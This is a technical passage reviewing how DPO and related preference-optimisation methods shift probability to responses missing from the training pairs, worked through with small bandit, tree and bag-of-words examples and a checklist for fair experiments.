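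The χ²PO loss by itself also does not control a response that appears in no pair. In the earlier bandit with reference policy (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), β = 0.5, and a first response that wins 70% of its comparisons with the second, the policy (0.019, 0.081, 0.900) minimises the χ²PO loss, although it gives 90% to the unseen third response. The theory excludes this policy through a separate assumption, that the implicit rewards of any two responses differ by a bounded amount. The unseen response's implicit reward is 10.8 above the first response's. For the DPO minimiser that gives the unseen response the same 90%, the difference is only 1.8, so a bound of 2 would exclude the χ²PO policy but allow the DPO policy.

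### A reference policy that does not match the data

The χ²PO guarantee assumes that the reference policy generated the responses in the data. Real datasets often break this assumption because they contain responses from other models. In their second experiment, Barla and colleagues kept the data distribution at (0.04, 0.93, 0.03) but changed the reference policy to (0.00025, 0.00025, 0.9995), with β = 0.001. This reference policy almost always picks arm 3, one of the worse arms and the rarest in the data.

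DPO still fails for the same reason as before. At β = 0.001, the reference policy's very strong preference for arm 3 amounts to only 0.008 in reward, so DPO essentially picks the arm with the highest estimate.

χ²PO fails for a different reason. It judges how well the data cover an arm by looking at the reference policy, and so treats arm 2 as highly uncertain and arm 3 as well understood. The data support the opposite conclusion. Always picking arm 2 has a C(π) of 4,000 when measured against the reference policy, compared with 1.08 when measured against the data.

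More data would not solve this, because even with the exact reward gap of 0.5, χ²PO with β = 0.001 gives arm 2 a probability of only 0.12, whereas DPO would give it almost 1. χ²PO would choose arm 2 if β were below about 0.0001, but one would have to know about the mismatch to pick a β that small.

PEPO instead measures uncertainty from the data. It splits the pairs into several disjoint parts and trains a DPO-like policy on each. It then shifts each policy's implicit rewards so that they average about zero over the data, takes each response's lowest value across the policies, and builds the final policy from these minimums. Arm 2 makes up 93% of the data, so its shifted reward is close to zero in every policy. The estimates for arms 1 and 3 vary widely between policies, so their minimums are low. PEPO worked in both experiments once the dataset was large enough.

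In a separate bandit with 20 arms, PEPO found the best arm with every ensemble size and all five seeds. It learned fastest with three members, because each additional member leaves less data for the others.

Tabular members that start from the same reference policy also give similar estimates for an arm that appears in no pair, because they all leave its logit unchanged. Taking the minimum therefore adds little pessimism for that arm, so these experiments are better evidence about rare responses than about unseen ones.

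### Removing the regularisation

Barla and colleagues also ran the task with β = 0, where DPO-like methods don't exist because their implicit rewards are multiples of β. They fitted the rewards first and compared three ways of using them. Plain reward maximisation picks the arm with the highest estimate. The second subtracts a χ² penalty with a coefficient of 40. The third, PERL, fits several reward models on separate parts of the data and picks the arm whose lowest estimate is highest.

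Plain reward maximisation has the same weakness as DPO, since a streak of chance wins for a rare arm is enough to make it wrongly favour that arm. The problem in this run therefore comes from the estimated rewards, not from how DPO represents them.

The run is less informative about χ² penalties because, with a coefficient of 40 and rewards that differ by about 0.5, the policy can hardly leave its reference. Even with exact rewards, the probability of arm 2 would rise only from 0.00025 to about 0.000253. The same penalty would look excellent with the matched reference policy, because that policy already picks the best arm 93% of the time.

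### Masking responses at random

Ma and colleagues doubted that the effect in the 8×8 experiment was typical. They suggested that it came from an extreme design in which one response per prompt is preferred and all the others are equal. Their own version has 20 prompts and 20 responses, and quality falls off gradually, with an underlying reward of −0.6·d², where d is a response's distance from the best one. The best response beats its neighbour in 65% of comparisons and a response two places away in 92%.

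To create unseen responses, they removed a random share of the prompt-response combinations from the training data. DPO, with β = 1, achieved the following rewards:

| Share removed | DPO | Best gradient-balanced variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.28 | 5.40 |
| 20% | 3.98 | 5.30 |
| 40% | 4.71 | 6.15 |

The variants change how strongly the loss pushes on the winner relative to the loser. DPO's reward is highest when the most responses are missing, and Ma and colleagues conclude that unseen responses may not harm performance. They also plotted the final policy for the 20% case and saw no obvious excess probability on the removed responses.

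This is fairly weak evidence against Xu and colleagues' claim. Average reward is only an indirect measure, because a policy can raise the probability of an unseen response that happens to be good. At a removal rate of 40%, the best response is missing for about eight of the 20 prompts. Four of the five variants also did best at 40%, which suggests that something the runs shared, such as the particular responses removed, made that case easier.

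The reference policy is also a problem, because Ma and colleagues produced it by running ordinary DPO for 300 steps. Any probability that moved to unseen responses during those steps therefore counts as part of the starting point. They also did not train a reward-model pipeline on the masked data. Their explanation of the 8×8 result remains plausible, but testing it would require repeating that experiment with only the preference rule changed.

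### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Train both methods on the same pairs, and draw a new set of pairs for each seed. Report how often each response appears, so that readers can tell rare responses from unseen ones.
- Use the same β for DPO and the pipeline, and check that both have converged, especially when β is small. For methods with a different penalty, such as χ²PO, the same β means a different strength, so tune it separately for each method.
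- Give the policy and the reward model the same features or architecture. Run a tabular version as well, since its exact solution is known and any difference there points to the optimiser or the starting scores.
- Run the pipeline on the preference prompts alone before adding new ones, and report the two results separately.
- Use enough seeds for the size of the effect. If a method fails on about half of all datasets, ten seeds estimate that failure rate with a standard error of 16 percentage points, and 100 seeds with one of 5.
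- Include the untrained reference policy in the results. In the matched three-arm bandit it already earns an average reward of 1.465 out of a possible 1.5, so a method can score well there by doing almost nothing.

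## Extending the example to sequences: a tree with one preferred path

A bandit treats each response as a single choice, but a language model generates a response token by token, and each token depends on the ones before it. Rafailov and colleagues therefore included a small multi-step problem in their 2024 work on overoptimization. The problem is a tree in which an action represents a token and a trajectory (a complete sequence of actions) represents a response.

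### The tree and its training data

The agent starts in state s_1 and can take any of three actions, a_0, a_1 and a_2, in every state. Transitions are deterministic, so the state records the actions taken so far, as a partial text records its tokens. The actions lead from s_1 to s_2, s_3 and s_4 respectively. The nine leaves are s_5 to s_7 below s_2, s_8 to s_10 below s_3, and s_11 to s_13 below s_4. The agent acts once more at a leaf, and every action there leads to the same terminal state.

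The policy is a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads the actions one at a time and predicts the next from its hidden state. Supervised training on three demonstrations produces the reference policy. Preference training then uses a single pair of trajectories, both of which are also demonstrations.

| Actions | States | Role |
|---|---|---|
| a_1, a_1, a_0 | s_1, s_3, s_9 | Demonstration, and winner of the pair |
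| a_0, a_0, a_0 | s_1, s_2, s_5 | Demonstration, and loser of the pair |
| a_2, a_2, a_2 | s_1, s_4, s_13 | Demonstration only |

The third demonstration counts as unseen because no preference pair contains it, but supervised training makes it likely. If the network learned the demonstrations perfectly, it would assign a third of its probability to this trajectory before preference training began.

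Anyone rebuilding the tree must also decide whether to count trajectories by states or by actions. There are nine paths through the states but 27 action sequences, because the last action can vary without changing the path. The policy assigns each of the 27 its own probability, and the DPO loss uses the last action too. If one plots a single action sequence per leaf, the nine curves may not sum to one. The legend of the plot for DPO at β = 0.01 also appears to swap the winner and the loser, so it is safer to rely on the written list above.

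### Results under three losses

Rafailov and colleagues trained the network with DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to trajectories outside the pair, concentrating it on a few of them.

The preferred trajectory often lost probability along with the rejected one. The pair's probability could shrink substantially under IPO and SLiC. One DPO run at β = 0.1 kept much of its probability on the preferred trajectory, but the curves were noisy, and three further runs with the same settings showed that this outcome was unreliable. The trends were similar at all three values of β. The paper gives these results only as curves, without averages, and doesn't state the network's size, the optimiser or the number of steps.

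Rafailov and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to the many minimisers of the DPO loss. That is plausible, but having just one pair makes the nine configurations less independent than they look. All three losses are functions g(x) of the same quantity,

x = β·( log π(w) − log π(l) − d ),

where w and l are the winning and losing trajectories and d is the value of log π(w) − log π(l) under the reference policy. The gradient with respect to the network's weights is

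g′(x)·β·∇( log π(w) − log π(l) ).

The loss function, β and the reference policy affect only the factor that multiplies the gradient, whose direction depends only on the current network. With plain gradient descent and small steps, every configuration therefore follows the same path from a given starting network, and only the speed and the stopping point differ. DPO never stops, while IPO and SLiC stop at x = 1, where the log-ratio of winner to loser has grown by 1/β, which is 2 at β = 0.5 and 100 at β = 0.01.

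This would explain the similar trends across β. It also means that repeated runs differ mainly because they start from different networks. With a single pair, every batch is the same, so a jagged curve within one run suggests that the steps are too large. Adam can leave the common path because it rescales each weight's gradient separately.

### What a shared state does

A trajectory's probability is the product of its step probabilities:

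log π(τ) = Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t).

An unseen trajectory can share steps with the preferred trajectory or the rejected one, so training on that pair changes the unseen trajectory's probability even if the policy is a table with separate logits for every state.

Ignoring the last action in such a table leaves nine trajectories. Suppose supervised training makes the three first actions equally likely and gives the demonstrated second action a probability of 0.9 in each branch. DPO then changes the logits in three states. At s_1, it raises a_1 and lowers a_0 by the same amount. Relative to the alternatives, it raises a_1 at s_3 and lowers a_0 at s_2. The table below shows the progress of training with small steps, where c is the total rise in the logit of a_1 at s_1.

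| Trajectory | Start | c = 1 | c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.300 | 0.607 | 0.850 |
| Loser | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.005 |
| Third demonstration | 0.300 | 0.220 | 0.068 |
| Each other path through s_3 | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| Each other path through s_2 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Each other path through s_4 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

The two unseen paths through s_3 double in probability. This could not happen in a one-step tabular bandit if the winner and loser started out equally likely, as they do here, because an unseen response in that setting gains probability only while the loser is more likely than the winner. The paths through s_3 gain because they share the winner's first action, whose probability rises faster than the probabilities of the alternatives at s_3 fall. With β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, these paths would take about 10^17 steps to return to a probability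 of 0.017. Whether this is desirable depends on whether other continuations of a good beginning are also good.

The tree also shows the squeezing effect of Ren and Sutherland at s_2, which cancels out in a one-step bandit. The loser passes through s_2 and the winner doesn't, so DPO only lowers the probability of the loser's action there. If both trajectories had begun with a_1, the updates at s_1 would have cancelled and s_3 would have behaved like an ordinary three-response bandit.

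The winner's probability rises at every step in this table, whatever the step size. So shared states alone can't explain why the preferred trajectory's probability fell in the experiment.

Rafailov and colleagues expect such a fall because the average of log(π/π_ref) over samples from the reference policy equals −KL(π_ref‖π), which is never positive, and the reference policy has usually been trained on preferred responses. But this constrains only the average. In the table at c = 1, the average is −0.31 even though the winner's probability has doubled. The reference policy in the tree also learned the loser and the third demonstration, and their drops in probability are enough to make the average negative.

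### What shared weights do

An RNN applies the same output weights in every state. An extreme case of this sharing is a policy with only three logits, used at every step regardless of the earlier actions. The winner is a_1, a_1, a_0 and the loser is a_0, a_0, a_0. The last steps cancel in the loss, which then depends only on twice the difference between the logits of a_1 and a_0. DPO raises the logit of a_1 and lowers that of a_0 at every step, including the last, where the winner has a_0.

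Starting from a uniform policy, with c again the rise in the logit of a_1, the probabilities are:

| c | Winner (a_1, a_1, a_0) | Loser (a_0, a_0, a_0) | Unseen (a_1, a_1, a_1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.0007 | 0.294 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.000004 | 0.651 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.00000001 | 0.858 |

The winner's probability rises briefly to 0.048 and then falls toward zero, while one unseen trajectory gains nearly all the probability. The DPO loss falls throughout. Rafailov and colleagues describe this pattern, in which probability moves from both members of the pair to very few others.

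An actual RNN can tell the steps apart, so it does not have to fail this way, but how well it learns the distinction from three demonstrations depends on its initial weights. The method of counting also matters, because the sequence a_1, a_1, a_1 visits the same states as the winner. The same result would be recorded as a complete success by an experimenter who counts nine paths and as a complete failure by one who counts 27 sequences.

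### Reading the logits as action values

Rafailov and colleagues offer another explanation, which builds on the multi-step derivation of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues published in *From r to Q*. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with the regularisation terms included, and let V(s) be the value of the state before the agent chooses. If s′ is the next state, then

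Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′),

V(s) = β·log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/β),

with V = 0 at the terminal state. The optimal policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β). This is a softmax with logits Q/β, so a model's logits can be read as action values divided by β.

The DPO loss follows from these equations. Along a trajectory, the sum of β·log(π/π_ref) equals the total reward minus V(s_1). Both trajectories in a pair start at s_1, so V(s_1) cancels when one sum is subtracted from the other, as the constant β·log Z does in the bandit.

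In the second equation, V(s′) sums over every action available in s′, including those that no data cover. The overoptimization paper warns that overestimating an unseen action therefore also inflates the value of the actions that lead to s′. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset, call this problem bootstrapping from out-of-distribution actions. As β shrinks, V approaches the largest action value, so Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a small β makes the estimates more optimistic and the problem worse.

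This is correct if one holds the rewards fixed, though not if one holds Q fixed, in which case V rises with β. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

V(s) = β·log Σ_a π_ref(a|s)·exp((r(s, a) + V(s′))/β).

Suppose the reference probabilities in a state are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and r + V(s′) is zero for the first two actions but mistakenly 1 for the third. V is then 0.14 at β = 0.5, 0.70 at β = 0.1 and 0.97 at β = 0.01. As β decreases, V moves from the average under the reference policy, which rarely takes the third action, towards that action's mistaken value of 1.

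However, this account explains the tree results poorly. Rafailov and colleagues show that any model's logits are the optimal action values for some reward function. The equations therefore hold whether a policy avoids unseen actions or favours them, so they don't determine which policy training will produce. DPO also lacks the step that makes bootstrapping harmful in Q-learning, which is copying the algorithm's own estimate of V(s′) into the training target for Q(s, a). In DPO, unseen actions enter only through the softmax normalisation.

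The runs also don't support the claim about β, since the trends were similar at all three values. But they were a poor test of it, because with one pair, β cannot change the path of small-step gradient descent, only how far the network moves along it. If IPO had put more probability on unseen trajectories at β = 0.01 than at 0.5, that would probably have been because its target was 50 times further away. A proper test needs several pairs, so that β can change their relative influence, and it should compare policies that have moved equally far from the reference.

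### Updating the reference policy

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, reran the tree experiment with more seeds and reported more of the settings. Their RNN has a hidden state of size 3 and one-hot inputs of size 4, which encode the three actions and a start symbol. If it is a plain RNN, it has about 40 weights, roughly as many as the 39 logits in a full table for the 13 states. They trained the RNN for 50 epochs on the three demonstrations and 200 epochs on the same pair, and plotted the mean and standard deviation over 100 seeds. They counted seven trajectories as out-of-distribution, including the third demonstration, but did not explain how they handled the last action.

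They compared the usual fixed reference policy with two ways of updating it. After every step, a soft update replaces the reference weights with a mixture of 60% current weights and 40% old reference weights. A hard update copies the current weights into the reference every eight steps. They call both updates trust-region methods, by analogy with optimisers that limit each move to a region around the latest solution.

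With a fixed reference model, DPO and IPO both raised the probability of unseen trajectories. Both kinds of update to the reference model reduced that probability and raised the probability of the preferred trajectory.

Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that DPO's gradient does not obviously require the winner's probability to fall, since the loss would also decrease if the winner's probability rose and the loser's fell. The second derivatives they compute approach zero as the loss falls, so the loss surface flattens. They hypothesize that a network that has begun to lower the probability of both trajectories then has trouble reversing course. Updating the reference returns x to zero and restores the curvature.

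A simpler explanation is that, with one pair, the reference policy affects only the size of the gradient, so updating the reference keeps the steps large without changing their direction. The same happens in the tabular bandit. From a uniform start with β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary DPO takes about 2,040 steps to reach c = 3, but resetting the reference after every step cuts this to 60. Both methods have the same policy at c = 3. Under IPO, updating the reference also moves the target further away, so training continues past the point where it would have stopped.

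The fixed-reference runs may therefore have been partway along a path on which unseen trajectories first gain probability and then lose it. Plotting each trajectory's probability against log π(w) − log π(l) instead of epochs would test this. If the curves for fixed and updated references coincide, updating the reference only sped up training. It then wouldn't stop DPO from favouring an unseen trajectory when the path leads to one, as it does for the policy with three logits. With many pairs, the reference also affects how much weight each pair gets, so this explanation doesn't apply directly to language models.

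Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which scores the winner and the loser separately instead of only their difference. With both weights set to 1, its loss for a pair is

σ( z − β·log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) ) + σ( β·log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) − z ),

where z is the average implicit reward of the policy's own samples, equal to β·KL(π‖π_ref). KTO showed no spread to unseen trajectories with either a fixed or an updated reference, and the preferred trajectory gained probability.

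The form of the loss may explain this. Suppose the first of three responses is preferred to the second, and the third is unseen. With the reference policy (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and β = 1, DPO gives the same loss to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96), while the KTO loss is 0.74 for the first policy and 0.99 for the second. Lowering the probabilities of both compared responses by the same factor leaves the DPO loss unchanged but raises the KTO loss, at least in this case.

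### The missing reward-model run

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the freedom in the fitted reward affects the policy directly in direct alignment algorithms, unlike in standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. But their appendix contains no reward model or PPO run for the tree, and Gorbatovski and colleagues don't describe one either, so the contrast rests on argument alone.

The argument isn't strong, because the pipeline has the same freedom here as in the bandit. In the three-logit example, suppose the reward model gives each action a fixed score, initialised at zero, and adds the scores along a trajectory. Fitting the pair gives a_1 a positive score and a_0 an equal negative one. The unseen a_1, a_1, a_1 then scores three times as much as the winner, and the exact KL-regularised optimum is the policy DPO reaches at the same fitted reward gap.

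A reward table with one score per trajectory gives a different result. In the nine-trajectory example, the scores can be set to give the winner the same advantage over the loser as DPO does at c = 1, with every unseen trajectory left at zero. The pipeline then lowers the probability of each of the other paths through s_3 from 0.017 to 0.012, while DPO raises it to 0.029. So the pipeline could look better than DPO or no better, depending on the reward model.

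The missing run would take little compute. For each of 100 seeds, both methods should start from the same supervised network and use the same pair, with a label that favours the winner 90% of the time. The target reward gap is then log 9, or 2.20, and both methods have a definite endpoint. The pipeline should be run with two reward models, a table of 27 scores starting at zero and an RNN of the same size as the policy with a single output at the end. The policy can be trained on the objective J summed over all 27 action sequences, which removes sampling noise. PPO should be a separate condition, so that its errors aren't mistaken for those of the reward model.

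Adding a condition that trains DPO with an exact KL penalty over the 27 sequences would separate the effect of the reward model from that of the KL penalty. Ma and colleagues suspect that PPO does better than DPO on unseen responses because of regularisation towards the reference policy, not because of the loss. If they are right, DPO with the exact penalty should do about as well as the pipeline.

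The experimenter also needs to assign a true reward to all 27 sequences, which neither paper does. At least two assignments are worth trying, one in which sequences that begin alike have similar rewards and one in which they don't. Sharing between sequences should help in the first case and hurt in the second. Each run should record all 27 probabilities at every step, and the comparison should include both the final policies and policies with equal KL divergence from the reference.

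## Judging whether probability on an unseen response is a mistake

Neither tree experiment assigns a true reward to the trajectories that gain probability, so neither can show whether the gain is harmful. Song and colleagues constructed a three-response example in which the response missing from the data is the best, so DPO is right to favour it. If the true reward of that response were low instead, the same training run would be a serious failure.

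### A shift towards the best response

Each response has two features: φ(y_1) = (1, 0), φ(y_2) = (½, ½) and φ(y_3) = (0, 1). The policy is a softmax with logits w·φ(y), so two weights determine all three logits. The reference weights are (1, 1), which makes the reference policy uniform. The preference pairs compare only y_1 and y_2.

Suppose y_2 wins. The DPO gradient moves the weights along φ(y_2) − φ(y_1) = (−½, ½). After a total move of (−t, t), the logits have changed by −t, 0 and t, and the policy is proportional to (e^(−t), 1, e^t). At t = 1 that gives (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). The probability of the unseen y_3 has doubled, while the winner and the loser have both become less likely. A tabular policy with the same uniform start raises the probability of y_2 at every step and lowers that of y_3, so the shared weights cause the shift.

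Song and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear in the same features. With reward weights of (1, 10), the three rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and y_2 beats y_1 in 98.9% of comparisons. The reward gap between y_1 and y_2 equals the gap between y_2 and y_3, so a linear model that learns one also learns the other. With unlimited comparisons and β = 1, training ends at t = 4.5, where the policy is optimal for the true reward and gives y_3 a probability of 0.989.

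If the true reward of y_3 is instead 0 and the other two rewards stay the same, the comparisons between y_1 and y_2 are unchanged, so DPO ends at the same policy. Expected true reward rises from 5.5 to 9.95 in the linear case, but falls from 2.17 to 0.06 when y_3 has reward 0. A reward model that is linear in these features extrapolates in the same way, so the reward-model pipeline also succeeds in the first case and fails in the second.

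The July 2024 version of the paper gives the reward weights as (10, 1), which makes y_1 the best response and y_3 the worst. With these weights, DPO would lower the probability of y_3, so reproducing the result that the paper describes requires (1, 10).

### When features cover a missing response

Coverage normally compares a policy's probabilities with those of the data distribution μ, and by that measure the data do not cover y_3. Song and colleagues use a version for linear models, in which Σ is the average of φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ over the data. It requires a finite bound on the average of φ(y)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(y) over the responses of every policy. If y_1 and y_2 each make up half of the data, φ(y)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(y) is 2 for both of them and 10 for y_3. The data therefore cover y_3 by this condition, although errors in the fitted reward can grow more there.

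The condition is too weak for preference data, which reveal only differences between rewards. If the features of y_3 were (1, 1), the quantity for y_3 would be 8 and the condition would still hold. But comparing y_1 with y_2 reveals only the difference between the two reward weights, while the reward gap between y_3 and y_2 depends on their sum, so the pairs would give no information about where y_3 ranks. The condition should instead require the feature difference between y_3 and a compared response to be a linear combination of the feature differences within the pairs. The original example meets this requirement because φ(y_3) − φ(y_2) equals φ(y_2) − φ(y_1).

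Song and colleagues also ran a larger version with 100 responses and 16 features. They drew 99 feature vectors at random, scaled so that the absolute values of each vector's entries sum to 1, and added a final response with features (1, 0, 0, …). The first reward weight is 5 and the others lie between −2 and 2, so the final response's reward of 5 is the highest possible. The 10,000 preference pairs involve only the first 50 responses, whose features span all 16 dimensions. Under both DPO and a reward-model method with a KL penalty, the best response gained probability although it appeared in no pair, and the preferred responses in the data lost probability on average.

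This experiment is close to the easiest case for extrapolation because the true reward is exactly linear, there are 625 comparisons per weight, and the random responses' rewards mostly lie between −1 and 1, far below the best response's 5. It confirms that the mechanism works, but it doesn't test what happens when extrapolating from the features gives wrong rewards.

A companion experiment removed the shared features. It used 500 responses with rewards drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, and 10,000 pairs drawn from the first 250. Song and colleagues report that the average probability of the 250 unseen responses rose over 5,000 iterations of DPO.

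That result is hard to explain. If a tabular policy starts uniform, with every logit at zero, each SGD update raises the preferred response's logit and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, so the 250 seen logits always sum to zero. The sum of their exponentials therefore never falls below its starting value of 250. Since the unseen logits stay at zero, the unseen responses' share can't exceed its initial 50%. A non-uniform start or the Adam optimiser could produce the reported rise, but the paper doesn't state the initialisation. Its plot also averages over all the unseen responses, good and bad, so it doesn't show whether the rise lowered the expected reward.

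Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, infer that DPO cannot promote good responses that are missing from the comparisons. They base this on a theorem that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of a high-reward response unchanged if the data do not cover it. In the three-feature-vector example, however, DPO raises the probability of such a response from 0.33 to 0.99. The theorem's proof updates the log-ratio of each response separately, which rules out shared parameters. Their advice to include high-reward responses in the data is still sensible, because few people can check in advance that a model will extrapolate correctly.

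### Strings that repeat the distinguishing token

Fisch and colleagues analyse a text model in which sharing parameters between responses has a less useful effect. Their bag-of-words policy has one logit θ_i per token and draws every token of a text independently from the same softmax. The probability of a text of length n therefore depends only on how often each token occurs in it, given by the count vector c(y). Training starts with all logits at zero and uses one pair of texts of equal length.

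They prove two propositions about this model. The first is that an upper bound on the winner's probability, exp(c(y_w)·θ − n·max_j θ_j), never increases during training. The second identifies the texts that benefit, which repeat a token with the largest entry in Δ = c(y_w) − c(y_l), the difference in token counts. The winner is never more likely than such a text ŷ, and the gap between their probabilities never shrinks.

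Both follow from the gradient, which always points along Δ. Throughout training, θ = sΔ, where s only grows, so the token that most distinguishes the winner from the loser has the highest logit.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, each text has two words, and "very good" is preferred to "very bad". The word "very" occurs in both texts and cancels, leaving logits of 0 for "very", s for "good" and −s for "bad". The table gives the probabilities of three of the nine possible texts.

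| s | "very good" (winner) | "very bad" (loser) | "good good" (unseen) | DPO loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.022 | 0.442 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.002 | 0.751 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 0.903 | 0.002 |

The winner's probability rises at first, peaks at 0.165, and is back to its starting value by s = 1.87. The upper bound allows this early rise because it starts at 1. The repeated word eventually has most of the probability.

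Similar texts lose more probability, as Fisch and colleagues point out. At s = 2, the winner keeps 92% of its starting probability if the two texts share one word, but only 13% if they share nine different words and the vocabulary grows to eleven. The loss doesn't push the shared words up or down, so they lose probability to "good", and in the second case the winner contains nine of them.

The three-logit policy in the tree example is also a bag-of-words model, and its unseen trajectory a_1, a_1, a_1 is the ŷ of the second proposition. A language model, like the RNN in that example, can condition on the earlier words, so it does not have to fail this way.

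Even here, whether favouring "good good" is a mistake depends on the true reward. If that reward counted occurrences of "good", then "good good" would be the best text available and DPO would have found it. It is a mistake because people who prefer "very good" to "very bad" are not asking for repetition.

### Similar pairs and opposite meanings

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses while the loss improves. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

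Each of their smallest experiments trained a language model on a single prompt, which asks whether it agrees with a statement, with one token per response. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose. The shift also occurred in other models. In Llama-3-8B, training the model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never".

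The explanation is close to the one for the example with three feature vectors. Razin and colleagues prove that in a simplified model, where training can adjust the network's final hidden state freely, the log-probability of any other token z grows at a rate proportional to

W_z·(W_w − W_l),

plus a term that is the same for every z. Here W_z is the token's unembedding, the vector of output weights that turns the hidden state into a logit for z. These vectors play the role of the features φ.

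Subtracting the unembeddings of two similar tokens removes most of what they have in common, including shared meaning. Suppose the first coordinate of an unembedding represents agreement and the second represents plainness, with "No" at (−1, 0.5), "Never" at (−1, −0.5) and "Yes" at (1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 1), which has no agreement component. If training to prefer "No" over "Never" changes only the hidden state, the logit of "Yes" rises twice as fast as that of "No". These coordinates are invented, but they show how a preference between two refusals to agree can promote agreement.

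The same thing happened in safety training, where it is clear which responses are bad. Razin and colleagues had a model write two responses to each unsafe prompt and labelled refusals as better than compliant responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. DPO then cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

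In some of these pairs, one or both responses complied. When only one did, it was always the loser. But the refusal rate also dropped when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals. In that run, the probability moved to compliant responses that appeared in no pair and were bad by the experiment's own standard. Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least alike, as measured by the model's hidden states, prevented the drop.

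### A policy class that is too small

A policy can also move in the wrong direction when every response appears in the data. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, a_1, a_2 and a_3, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts uniform, at θ = 0, and can raise the probability of a_1 only by lowering that of a_2.

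The example includes all three pairs, with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model. But far more of the comparisons are between a_1 and a_3 than between the other pairs. Because a_1 is better than a_3, fitting those comparisons requires a positive θ, which lowers the probability of a_2, the best response. Exactly minimising the DPO loss at β = 1 gives the following results.

| Share of comparisons | θ | Policy (a_1, a_2, a_3) | Expected reward |
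|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 2.00 |
| One third for each pair | −0.43 | (0.205, 0.481, 0.314) | 2.17 |
| 80% a_1 and a_3, 10% for each other pair | 0.31 | (0.442, 0.236, 0.323) | 1.91 |

If the other two pairs are equally common, θ has the wrong sign when comparisons of a_1 with a_3 make up more than about 65% of the data. Drawing both responses in each pair from the uniform reference policy would make all three pairs equally common and give θ the correct sign, so this failure requires pairs that were drawn from another source or filtered.

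More data in the same proportions would not fix the error. A tabular policy would, because it can match all three reward gaps at once, whatever the proportions. The reward-model pipeline also avoids the error if its reward model is tabular. Given the true rewards, it moves θ below zero, because raising a_2's probability at the expense of a_1's increases the expected reward. In the bandit by Shi and colleagues, DPO left a restricted policy at its starting point, whereas here DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training.

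Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not enough for DPO to find the optimal policy. The uniform reference has global coverage, since no policy can give a response more than three times the probability that the reference gives it. Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is sufficient, but they also assume that the policy's implicit rewards are accurate on the reference policy's responses. No value of θ satisfies that assumption here, so the two results are compatible.

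### Reporting reward beside probability

The two causes of failure need different remedies, and a small example can separate them by varying the data and the policy independently. The table reuses the responses y_1, y_2 and y_3, with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The true rewards are 1 for y_1, 5.5 for y_2, and either 10 or 0 for y_3. The reference policy is assumed to be uniform, with β = 1 and unlimited comparisons split equally among the pairs used.

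| Policy and comparisons | Probability of y_3 if its reward is 10 | Expected reward | Probability of y_3 if its reward is 0 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.333 | 5.50 | 0.333 | 2.17 |
| Linear, y_1 and y_2 only | 0.989 | 9.95 | 0.989 | 0.06 |
| Linear, all pairs | 0.989 | 9.95 | 0.234 | 2.22 |
| Tabular, y_1 and y_2 only | 0.094 | 5.88 | 0.094 | 4.94 |
| Tabular, all pairs | 0.989 | 9.95 | 0.004 | 5.43 |

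When y_3 is bad, adding the missing comparisons stops the linear policy from favouring it. The expected reward still only reaches 2.22, because a linear policy cannot put y_2 above both of the others. Replacing the linear policy with a tabular one gives 4.94 even without the extra comparisons, so in this case the small policy class lowers the reward more than the missing data does. When y_3 is good, the same replacement lowers the reward from 9.95 to 5.88, because a tabular policy cannot learn to favour a response that is missing from the comparisons.

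The probability of y_3 would be misleading as the only score. It is 0.989 in both the best and the worst result in the table, and a value of 0.094 looks safe even when y_3 is good and training has achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain in expected reward. In the example by Gopalan and colleagues, the probability on unseen responses is zero by definition, yet training still does harm.

An experimenter should therefore write down the true reward of every response before training, including those that appear in no pair. Choosing the rewards afterwards makes it too easy to count any response's gain in probability as a failure. It is worth running at least two reward assignments that agree on the compared responses and differ on the unseen ones, as the table does. If the labels are the same, any difference in expected reward comes from the unseen responses alone.

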